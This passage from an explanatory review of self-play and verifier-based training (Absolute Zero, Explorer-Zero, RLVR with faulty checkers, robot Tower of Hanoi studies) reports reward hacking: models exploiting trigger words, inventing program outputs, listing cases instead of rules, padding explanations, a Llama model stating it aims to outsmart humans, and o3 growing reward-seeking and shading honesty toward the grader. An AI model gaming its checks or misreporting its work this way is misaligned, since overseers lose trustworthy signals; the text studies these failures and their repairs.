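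If the solver succeeded in two of eight attempts, for example, the proposer would receive a reward of 0.75. The reward would be highest, at 0.875, for a task the solver managed only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty.

Suppose half of the solver's deduction answers are right and the rest are wrong but well formatted. Their rewards average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so right answers count as +1 in the update and wrong ones as −1. Each task type has its own average, so answers to a harder type aren't penalized for earning lower rewards than answers to an easier one.

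Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the researchers say that even this was unnecessary. One model with 7 billion weights, already specialised for code, improved its average score on standard programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of this size, trained on 57,000 problems collected by people, scored 48.6.

That earlier model, however, started from the general version of the same pretrained model, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 when it started there too. Training on human problems also did better with a different pretrained model, Llama 3.1, scoring 20.5 points against 19.2 for self-made tasks. Self-made tasks came close to human problems in these comparisons but beat them only when training started from the code-specialised version.

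The improvement in mathematics is more surprising because the model practised only on code. The code-specialised model gained 15.2 points, while models trained on human coding problems gained 0.65 points on average. Most of those models started from a version that was already good at mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from the same code-specialised model are a fairer comparison, and they gained about 4 points, still far less than 15.2.

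Absolute Zero used no labels or human-written tasks, but its starting model had learned from a vast amount of human text and code. People also wrote the prompts, the three task types and the safety filter. Larger starting models gained more, with improvements rising from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 13.2 at 14 billion, so the method seems to build on what the model learned in pretraining.

The executor checks only the model's answers, not the rest of what it writes. During one task, the Llama model wrote that its aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues treat this as a safety concern. The reward would not discourage such a statement if the final answer was right.

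### Tasks found by exploring

Absolute Zero can invent tasks inside the Python interpreter, but an assistant that has to use other people's apps can't know in advance which tasks are possible. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) lets the proposer find out which tasks are possible by taking actions. It was tested in October 2026 in three simulators: a text-based household, a text-based science laboratory and AppWorld, a set of imitation phone and web apps.

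In the household, for instance, the proposer might look around, find an apple, wash it and put it in the fridge. It then describes this as a task, and the program saves the final state of the simulated house. The proposer can also mark intermediate results, such as the washed apple, as subtasks. A solver later receives only the description and starts from the original state. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the saved final state. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of subtasks it completed. The task must be possible because the proposer has already done it.

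The subtasks address a weakness of all-or-nothing rewards. Training compares several attempts at the same task, so the solver learns nothing when they all earn the same reward. If the solver succeeds with probability p, all G attempts earn the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With p = 0.05 and eight attempts, that happens 66% of the time. Now suppose that each completed subtask earns partial reward, and that failed attempts complete none, one or two subtasks with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Even if all eight attempts fail, the chance that they earn the same reward is only 0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸, or about 0.4%.

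Liu and colleagues compared this training with reinforcement learning on tasks that people had written and annotated. The numbers are percentages of test tasks completed:

| Training | Household | Science laboratory | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the pretrained model | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-annotated tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-annotated tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

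Explorer-Zero achieved 84% to 92% of the improvement from human tasks. Human data was still better than self-play alone, unlike in Go, and was most useful when added after self-play. However, the version that combined them trained for 200 more steps than the version with only human tasks, which may account for some of its lead.

The saving in human work could be large, since AppWorld reports that generating its data took five months of effort. Explorer-Zero still relied on simulators and starting states that people had built, and on rules for deciding when two states match. For example, these rules ignore which of two identical apples the solver moved.

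The check is also less exact than a proof checker. It compares the solver's result with what the proposer did, while the solver follows the proposer's written description. A filter confirms that the objects and apps in the description appeared in the proposer's actions, but not that the description is complete. If the proposer washed the apple and didn't mention it, a solver that did exactly as asked could lose the reward.

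### What the ablations isolate

The published comparisons come close to isolating what the symbolic component contributes to training, but each has a limitation:

| System | Comparison | Result | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Playing with and without search | Ratings of 5,185 and 3,055 | Search during play, not during training |
| AlphaGeometry | Engine with and without algebraic rules | 14 and 7 of 30 problems | Rules only, with no network |
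| AlphaGeometry | Engine with its own language model and with GPT-4 | 25 and 15 of 30 problems | Training on the engine's examples, but also the model |
| Absolute Zero | Full system and versions with fewer task types or an untrained proposer | 46.8 points and 43.3 to 45.4 | The choice of tasks; the executor stays |
| Explorer-Zero | Saved final state and the solvers' most common final state, on AppWorld | 45.8% and 29.5% | The check, but also how the proposer makes tasks |

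A player rated 200 points higher in Go wins about 75% of games, so the search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger during play. Without it, AlphaGo Zero was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo. This supports Marcus's case for keeping symbolic operations in the finished system, but it doesn't measure how much the search improved the network's training.

The Explorer-Zero comparison, which leaves out the subtask rewards, is the closest to a direct test. Results improved in all three simulators when a state the proposer had reached replaced a majority vote among solvers. But the comparison also changed the proposer, which now explored before writing its tasks, so better tasks may explain part of the gain.

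A single working system can still show that a method is possible. AlphaGo Zero showed that superhuman play at Go doesn't require human examples, and no ablation could change this. But success in one field doesn't show that a method will work in another, and good results under fixed rules are weak evidence of robustness. AlphaGo Zero always played the same game, and Explorer-Zero's solvers were trained and tested in the same simulators. Winning 100 games against an earlier program is also little evidence of how a system would do against opponents who search for weaknesses, and such opponents have since beaten strong Go programs.

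### Where a checker exists

These successes depend on rules that are complete, quick to apply and close to the real goal. The rules of Go cover every possible position, so a program can always determine which moves are legal and who has won. Lean's kernel can check any proof written in its language, and Python can run any valid program, although some programs never finish. Drivers, by contrast, regularly meet situations that no traffic rule covers.

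The rules must be fast to apply because training uses them so often. If a game of Go lasts about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games required about 1.6 trillion simulations. The system could run 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds. Laboratory tests of candidate drugs could never provide feedback on this scale, even if every test gave the right answer.

Go fully meets the third condition, because winning is the whole aim of the game and the checker measures exactly that. Lean proofs meet it almost as well, provided that the formal statement means what its author intended. Absolute Zero meets it less well, because nobody needs the outputs of programs that a model made up for practice. The executor guarantees that the answers are right, but only the benchmarks could show whether the practice was useful.

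Proof checkers also withstand optimisation well, but they are hard to apply in other fields. Reddy M and Karmakar point out that nobody can yet translate a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into a form that a proof checker could check. They add that requiring checkable reasoning may exclude sound intuitions that are hard to formalise.

Researchers are trying to extend the range of checkable tasks. Liu and colleagues mention several systems from 2026, including one that generates programming problems with formal verification, one that takes the answers to search questions from retrieved documents, and one that tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. A system called J-Zero can train on open-ended tasks, but it uses a learned judge instead of a symbolic checker.

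### Checkable and open-ended tasks

If automatic checkers are responsible for much of AI's recent progress, models should be improving faster on tasks that have such checkers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with easily verified results and performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but note that most tests of whether it can automate AI research use verifiable tasks. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research and write papers on it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

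METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar difference in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

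This pattern is consistent with checkers driving progress, but it has other possible explanations. Open-ended tasks are often longer and less clearly specified, and experts may grade them more strictly than a program would. A stronger test would be to train a model only on checkable tasks and measure how much it improves on open-ended ones. Absolute Zero improved at mathematics after practice on code, which shows that skills can transfer between fields, but a program can check answers in both.

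## Training experiments with faulty checkers

AlphaProof and Absolute Zero trained against checkers whose verdicts are almost always right. Most automatic checkers are less reliable. A test suite can miss a bug, and a program that compares answers may reject 0.5 when the expected answer is 1/2. For rules to replace human labels outside a few formal fields, training has to work even when the checker makes mistakes. Researchers have trained models against checkers with known faults to see what the models learn.

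### From a verdict to an update

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the language model usually writes several answers to the same problem, and the checker gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The training program then calculates an advantage for each answer i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

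Suppose the model writes eight answers and the checker accepts only the two that are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If the checker also accepts one wrong answer, all three accepted answers get +1.29, and training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as each right one. If the checker instead rejects one of the right answers, that answer gets −0.38 and becomes less likely.

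The model learns only from differences in reward within a group, so it learns nothing when all eight answers earn the same reward, as with Explorer-Zero's solver. A checker that scores every answer too low by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the group's mean reward removes the error.

### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when a checker errs at random. Let FPR be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and FNR the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and a wrong answer earns FPR. The difference between them is:

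J = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR

Subtracting the group's mean lowers both averages equally, so the gap between them is still J. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, makes the gap in average advantage J/σ.

For example, a checker with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10% has a J of 0.7. If the model gets half its answers right, the average reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and σ is √(0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.5. Right answers then have an advantage about 1.4 higher than wrong ones. A perfect checker would produce a gap of 2, so this one provides about 70% of the signal.

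Rad and colleagues use the gap to describe how p, the probability of a wrong answer, changes during training:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Random errors with a positive J therefore slow learning without changing the final result. The equation also implies that a model with p = 1, which never produces a right answer, can't start learning however good its checker is.

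In experiments on Python programming, learning did reverse when J passed zero, but the final scores also depended on the type of error. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports that a model trained at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a model trained without errors. Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so a model that learns more slowly may never catch up.

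Some models can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model of about the same size collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was then 0.4. A related Qwen model improved on the same benchmark with purely random rewards, so some of the Qwen result may have little to do with the checker.

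J is also useful only while the error rates stay the same. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers right, and the checker's only fault is that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. If 1% of the wrong answers contain the phrase, J is 0.99, which looks excellent. But answers with the phrase always receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0.2 on average, so training makes the phrase more common until every answer contains it. The same checker then has a false-positive rate of 100% and a J of 0.

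### How often real checkers are wrong

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers such checkers accept are right, but that the checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. Many of these rejections depend on how the checker is configured. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten answers, which were all mathematically equivalent to the reference answers.

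Language models used as checkers tend instead to err by accepting wrong answers. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, so J was 0.90. A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, so J was 0.50.

Tests for code often accept incorrect programs, because a few tests can't cover everything a program might do. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of software repairs, a repeated search for weaknesses found an incorrect repair that passed the tests. Automatically generating more tests doesn't always help. When language models wrote tests to fill the gaps, 61.9% of the tests wrongly rejected the reference solution.

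Proof checkers have a different weakness. Lean's kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match what its author meant. For example, natural numbers in Lean can't be negative, so 2 − 3 = 0 is a theorem. An author who chooses natural numbers where the problem needs integers may end up with a statement that is much easier than the original or impossible to prove. AlphaProof wasn't rewarded for answering the original question during training, but a system that was would be rewarded wrongly for a valid proof of a mistranslated statement.

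Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, 398 of which the auditors confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were vacuously true, which inflates scores, and others were unprovable, which lowers them. In a system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them, only 84.5% of the accepted answers were right. The proof checker was sound in these cases, and the errors came from the translation.

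Researchers measured nearly all these rates on a fixed collection of answers, but a model's answers change as it trains. One checker without reference answers went from accepting 32% of wrong answers to 83% as the model writing them became stronger. That measurement took place outside training, so it suggests a danger for RLVR but doesn't show how large that danger is.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

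Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately added faults to a checker for arithmetic. The problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always calculate the right answer, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the faulty rewards. They trained two models for 500 steps against each version of the checker. The numbers are percentages of new problems solved on a single attempt:

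| Fault in the checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | OLMo 3, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a certain opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
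| Accepts any answer with a word linked to writing code | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random checker errors did little damage to the Qwen model and more to OLMo. Checkers that rejected one format did almost no harm because the models switched to another. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed learning. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers whose language the identification program got wrong.

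False positives that a model could trigger were much worse, and the two trigger words had very different effects. With the opening word, the model learned to start with that word and then work through the sum more or less correctly. Once every answer earned the full reward, the reward no longer favored better answers. With the other word, the model learned to write a program for the sum and then make up its output, because it could not run the program.

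The collapse happens because training compares each answer's reward with the average. Early on, solving a problem step by step gives the right answer only some of the time, so its average reward is well below 1. Writing a program and inventing its output receives a reward of 1 every time. Step-by-step solving is therefore below average, and training makes it less likely even though it is the only method that could lead to right answers.

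J cannot explain this result. The checker with the code-related word accepted every right answer, so its false-negative rate was 0 and J could not fall below 0. According to the analysis of random errors, the worst possible outcome was then a model that learned nothing, but the Qwen model was far less accurate after training than before.

To find which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase, they took the answers that contained it before training and averaged their advantages under a perfect checker. A positive average means the phrase tends to accompany right answers. Rewarding such phrases stopped progress early but did not undo the gains already made. Common phrases with a negative average caused collapse, while rarer ones tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.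 Of two phrases with nearly the same average (−0.14 and −0.13), the one that appeared in 5.9% of answers did no harm, and its model finished at 89% accuracy, while the one that appeared in 12.8% left its model at 2%.

The effect of a fault depends on the model as well as the checker. A third model, already trained to follow instructions, never produced the code-related word during training, so the fault that ruined the other two did not affect it.

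A checker that makes fewer errors doesn't necessarily do less damage either. One checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and two others accepted them only above or only below it. The one-sided checkers accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because they trained the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

### Listing examples instead of finding a rule

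The trigger words were artificial, but Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a fault that someone might easily overlook in a real checker. A model reads descriptions of several trains and has to write a logical rule for which ones go east. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker runs the rule on the trains in the problem and compares the results with their labels.

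The answer "train 0 goes east" also passes. It gives the right result for both trains, but it only lists cases, so it is useless for any other train. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, since the final answers are right for the wrong reason.

Helff and colleagues detect such lists by renaming the objects. They change "train 0" and "train 1" to new names, keep the cars and colours the same, and run the answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list fails because the trains it mentions no longer exist. This test needs no extra labels, since renaming a train doesn't change where it goes.

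They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the rewards for trains with their original names and for renamed trains rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward for the original names kept rising while the reward for renamed trains stalled, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the checker that used renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero throughout. This is direct evidence that the fault caused the behaviour and that a better symbolic check removed it.

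Renaming removes only one shortcut. The new checker would still accept a rule that listed the exact combination of cars in each eastbound train, as long as no westbound train had one of those combinations. Such a rule contains no names but may not work on new trains, so a checker would also need to test rules on new trains to catch it.

Helff and colleagues also tested finished models. Several trained with RLVR wrote lists in some of their answers, but none of the models they classed as trained without it did. On the 250 hardest problems, the small model GPT-5 nano wrote lists in 184 cases, while the full GPT-5 did so once. Across all 1,000 problems, GPT-5 mini went from no lists to more than 80 when it was given more computation for reasoning. These models are now old, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained them. Two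 OLMo 3 models that did train with RLVR wrote no lists. The later OLMo 3.1 had more RLVR and wrote 13, which fits the idea that models find more faults in a checker when they train for longer.

### An exact measure of the damage

In the train experiment, true performance stopped improving, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which it fell while the reward rose. The task comes from access control, where a program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so another program can work out exactly which features determined any decision.

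A language model had to explain decisions by citing the features responsible. The exact score combines precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (the share of a sufficient reason that the model cited). If three features decide a case and the model cites only those three, it scores 1. If it adds five irrelevant ones, recall is still 1, but precision falls to 3/8 and the combined score to about 0.55.

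One faulty checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. An answer that cited all ten features always passed, so the checker could not penalise unnecessary citations. After 150 training steps, the faulty checker scored the model at 0.940, but the model's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A typical answer late in training cited eight features when three were enough. Models trained on the exact score averaged 0.871 over two runs, so the task was learnable and the checker's fault caused the drop.

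Other faults had different effects:

| Checker used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Tests only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Tests only whether the model states the right decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanations | 0.865 |

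The checker that looked only at the decision accepted almost everything, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the answers in a group earned the same reward and the model learned nothing. Misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupts about 80% of the answers.

The checker with a missing rule did no detectable harm, although its scores averaged more than 0.3 too low. It usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and training uses only the comparison within each group. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker gave the worse of two explanations the higher score, counting ties as half. The rate was 21% for the sufficiency test and 50% for the checker that checked only the decision. In the first set of runs, this rate predicted the damage well once they allowed for steps without a signal. In those runs, overestimating quality did about 2.3 times as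 much damage as underestimating it.

The sufficiency test also gave worse results than exact training in all ten runs with different software, models and settings, clearly so in seven, but the gap was smaller than in the original runs. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an original average of 0.218. The researchers tested several explanations for this difference, but none accounted for it. All the models were small, with about 4 billion weights, and explaining access decisions is an unusually tidy task.

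### Why the training record can't reveal the errors

Arunkumar and colleagues could see the damage only because they had an exact score. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record can't replace such a score. They compare two cases with the same model, problems and checker, where every accepted answer is right in the first case but some are wrong in the second. The checker gives identical rewards in both, so the updates and answers are also identical, and no program given only this record can tell the cases apart. The proof assumes that there is no other source of information about correctness, which is not true if a person reads the answers.

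The reward can rise while the share of right answers falls. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that the share of right answers is p × (1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the reward goes up by 30 points, but the share of right answers falls from 45% to 40%. Moya and colleagues show that this happens whenever the shift towards wrong answers outweighs the gain in acceptance. They also find a feedback loop in which the more often a model produces accepted wrong answers, the more those answers contribute to the next update.

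### Faults that did little harm

Weak tests don't always spoil training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a coding model with 1.5 billion weights on 250 short Python tasks. One version earned rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a separate set of about a hundred tests per task. Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data.

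The weak tests made success in training look 8.4 points higher than it was. But on new tasks, the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points below the other model, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set of tests and confirmed that 48% were wrong. The share was similar or higher for two other small models. However, rewarded wrong programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. The experiment lasted 400 steps, which may be too short for a model to discover anything worse.

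Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong the Same Way* for why these results differ so much from those of Egashira and colleagues. A wrong program that passes three weak tests on one task is usually no use on another, whereas a trigger word works on every problem. Because a network uses the same weights for all problems, each time the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on all of them, and each rejection makes it less likely. Roughly, a wrong answer becomes more common if the share of problems on which it passes is higher than the share of all the model's answers that pass.

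Researchers trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right product and one wrong number, so the false-positive rate never changed. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong number. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong number, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all the problems had the same wrong number, the share ended at 16% on average, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. Giving each problem its own weights nearly eliminated the effect.

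The ten runs averaged 16% but ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median was slightly below the starting value. With a larger step size, all ten runs ended well above the starting value. When Li and colleagues varied the number of problems sharing an error and the false-positive rate, the first explained 43% of the variation in results and the second explained 12%. There is good evidence that shared errors are more dangerous than isolated ones, but whether they grow depends on the training settings, and nobody has tested the rule on a large model.

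The idea implies a problem for general-purpose checkers. A single rule can apply to any number of examples, so a fault in the rule may affect all of them, whereas people who label by hand make many mistakes that are unrelated to one another.

### Repairs and their cost

The most direct repair is a stricter checker. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated deliberately awkward answers and ran them through checkers before any training. A simple mathematics checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers, and a stricter version accepted none of them. Ray also compared two existing open-source checkers. One accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers and the other accepted none, and both accepted all 40 right ones. But the stricter of these two could read only 76 of the 100 answers, while the other could read 90, so it might reject right answers in formats that the test did not include.

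Occasional access to a better checker also helps. When Egashira and colleagues used an exact checker at one step in ten, models that would have stopped improving early mostly recovered. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work, so the fault would matter again if the exact checker were removed.

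Moya and colleagues instead audit some of the accepted answers for correctness and use the results to adjust each training update. In their experiment with a language model, this reversed a decline in correctness. If people do the auditing, their verdicts are human labels, though far fewer than ordinary supervised training needs.

Gupta and Joshi list several other repairs that worked. Sending rejected answers to a small second checker raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. Closing loopholes in the programs that grade software agents cut the share of exploited tasks from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks the agents solved. Training a language-model judge on its known weaknesses prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without this training, although a new search found further weaknesses in the repaired judge.

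When errors are random and their rates are known, a formula can also correct the training updates. It raised one score from 20.4 to 31.2, but failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own typical mistakes. No repair in the survey had been shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

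### Learning to please the grader

A model that exploits one fault in its grader may have learned only that exploit, or it may have learned a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whatever the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this general strategy reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards good work, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that aims to do the task well.

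To separate the two, the researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader:

1. They wrote synthetic articles and papers in which the grader rewards one coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
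3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used the first style.

The grader gap is the difference between the two counts. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents might make a style more common just by mentioning it, but comparing two copies should cancel out that effect.

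Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The late version was also much more likely to adjust its honesty to what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they measured a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second such model changed much less.

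Reward-seeking makes the quality of the checker more important, because the model may look for faults it has not yet been rewarded for exploiting. It also threatens robustness even when the checker is perfect, because a finished system often works where no one is grading it. The o3 experiment does not show that symbolic checkers in particular cause the problem. The researchers' definition of a grader also includes learned reward models and human-designed monitors.

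The effect also doesn't appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on published versions of OLMo 3 from before and after RLVR and found no such change. OLMo is a different model with a different training history, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that any RLVR produces reward-seeking.

The variety of training tasks is one possible explanation for the difference between o3 and OLMo. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is unlikely at the start, provided that the training is varied enough. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of problem, while a trick for one kind earns rewards only on that kind. Li and colleagues similarly found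 that an error is more likely to survive when many problems share it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework meant to identify which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers have mostly argued about this question in qualitative terms. Training otherwise identical models on narrow and varied sets of tasks, then measuring their grader gaps, would test whether variety explains the difference between o3 and OLMo.

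## Tests under changed conditions and deliberate attack

Premise 4 of the argument for symbolic guidance is that what a network learns will hold outside its training conditions. Researchers can test this by changing the conditions, or by searching for inputs that make a system fail, and then comparing systems with and without symbolic parts. If the system with symbolic parts does better, there are three possible explanations:

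- Its rules are exact, so they still hold for inputs unlike those in training.
- It recognises its inputs more accurately, perhaps because it has a separately trained object detector.
- Its task is easier, because people supplied structure that the other system had to work out from examples.

Only exact rules are specific to symbolic components, since engineers could also give a purely neural system a good detector or divide its task into steps. In most of these tests, both systems learn from labels or demonstrations, so the tests measure robustness but not whether rules can replace labels.

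### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of controlling a simulated robot arm on a version of the puzzle that uses blocks instead of discs.

The learned system was π0, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written command and outputs arm movements. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 scripted demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. The neuro-symbolic system trained on only 50 scripted demonstrations, each a single move. It works as follows:

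1. From the demonstrations, a logic solver infers when a move is allowed and what it changes.
2. For a new game, a user specifies the starting position and the goal, and a planning program finds a sequence of moves.
3. A detector locates the blocks in the camera images.
4. Small networks carry out each move.

*Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced the method, gives the rule the solver inferred for this puzzle. A disc can move if nothing is on top of it or its destination, and the destination is larger than the disc.

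The researchers also trained a second copy of π0 to follow commands for single steps, such as "Pick the red block", and gave it a perfect plan for every game. The table shows how often each system succeeded:

| Task | Neuro-symbolic system | π0 with one general command | π0 with a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, absent from training | 78% | 0% | 0% |

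Most of the gap in the three-block result seems to come from badly executed moves rather than poor planning. Solving the puzzle takes seven moves. If each one succeeds 87% of the time, all seven succeed 0.87⁷ = 38% of the time, which is close to the 34% that π0 achieved. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements. Even the copy with a perfect plan didn't finish a single game.

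Moving blocks was easier for the neuro-symbolic system because its networks received the positions of the relevant blocks relative to the gripper, while π0 had to work from the images. The study did not include a version of π0 with the same detector, so better perception and an easier task could together explain most of the three-block gap.

Exact rules matter more with four blocks. The planner can find the 15 moves as reliably as it found seven, so only errors in carrying them out add up. If errors in single moves were π0's only problem, it should have finished about 12% of the four-block games. Instead, it appeared to repeat the three-block game, moving the first block to the right-hand platform when four blocks require moving it to the middle. The copy with a perfect plan also moved the block to the right, although it was told to move it to the middle.

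This is good evidence that π0 had learned particular games instead of how to solve the puzzle. It is weaker evidence about learned systems in general, because π0 dates from 2024 and its fine-tuning data contained no complete game with four blocks. GPT-5, also a neural network, wrote an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts when given the rules and pictures of the start and the goal.

The fine-tuning software also applied an unnecessary conversion to the movement data, though Duggan and colleagues report that turning it off didn't change the overall pattern. The number of trials is unclear, because they give averages over 50 games but 95% of 50 isn't a whole number.

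Both systems trained with supervision, copying demonstrations that a script produced. The neuro-symbolic system also needed a trained detector and human labels for the transitions between states. The only such label for this puzzle was "move", so the human effort was small.

Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* presents the study as support for hybrid systems. He writes that the learned models worked fine on small versions of the puzzle and broke down on larger ones, but a 34% success rate is too low to call fine. He acknowledges that the neuro-symbolic system is purpose-built, and that a general one would have to determine for itself what each task needs.

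A second robot study, *NS-VLA* (2026), tested a hybrid on a real arm. The system turns an instruction into a plan and gives the neural network only the current step. With objects in random positions, it succeeded in 60% of 100 trials, compared with 40% for a learned controller called VLA-Adapter. If the trials were independent, the true difference is probably between 6 and 34 percentage points. This system also learned from demonstrations. Because its plan divides the task for the network, a likely explanation for the higher success rate is again that the network had an easier task, although step-by-step commands did not help π0 in the Hanoi study.

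### Measuring perception and reasoning separately

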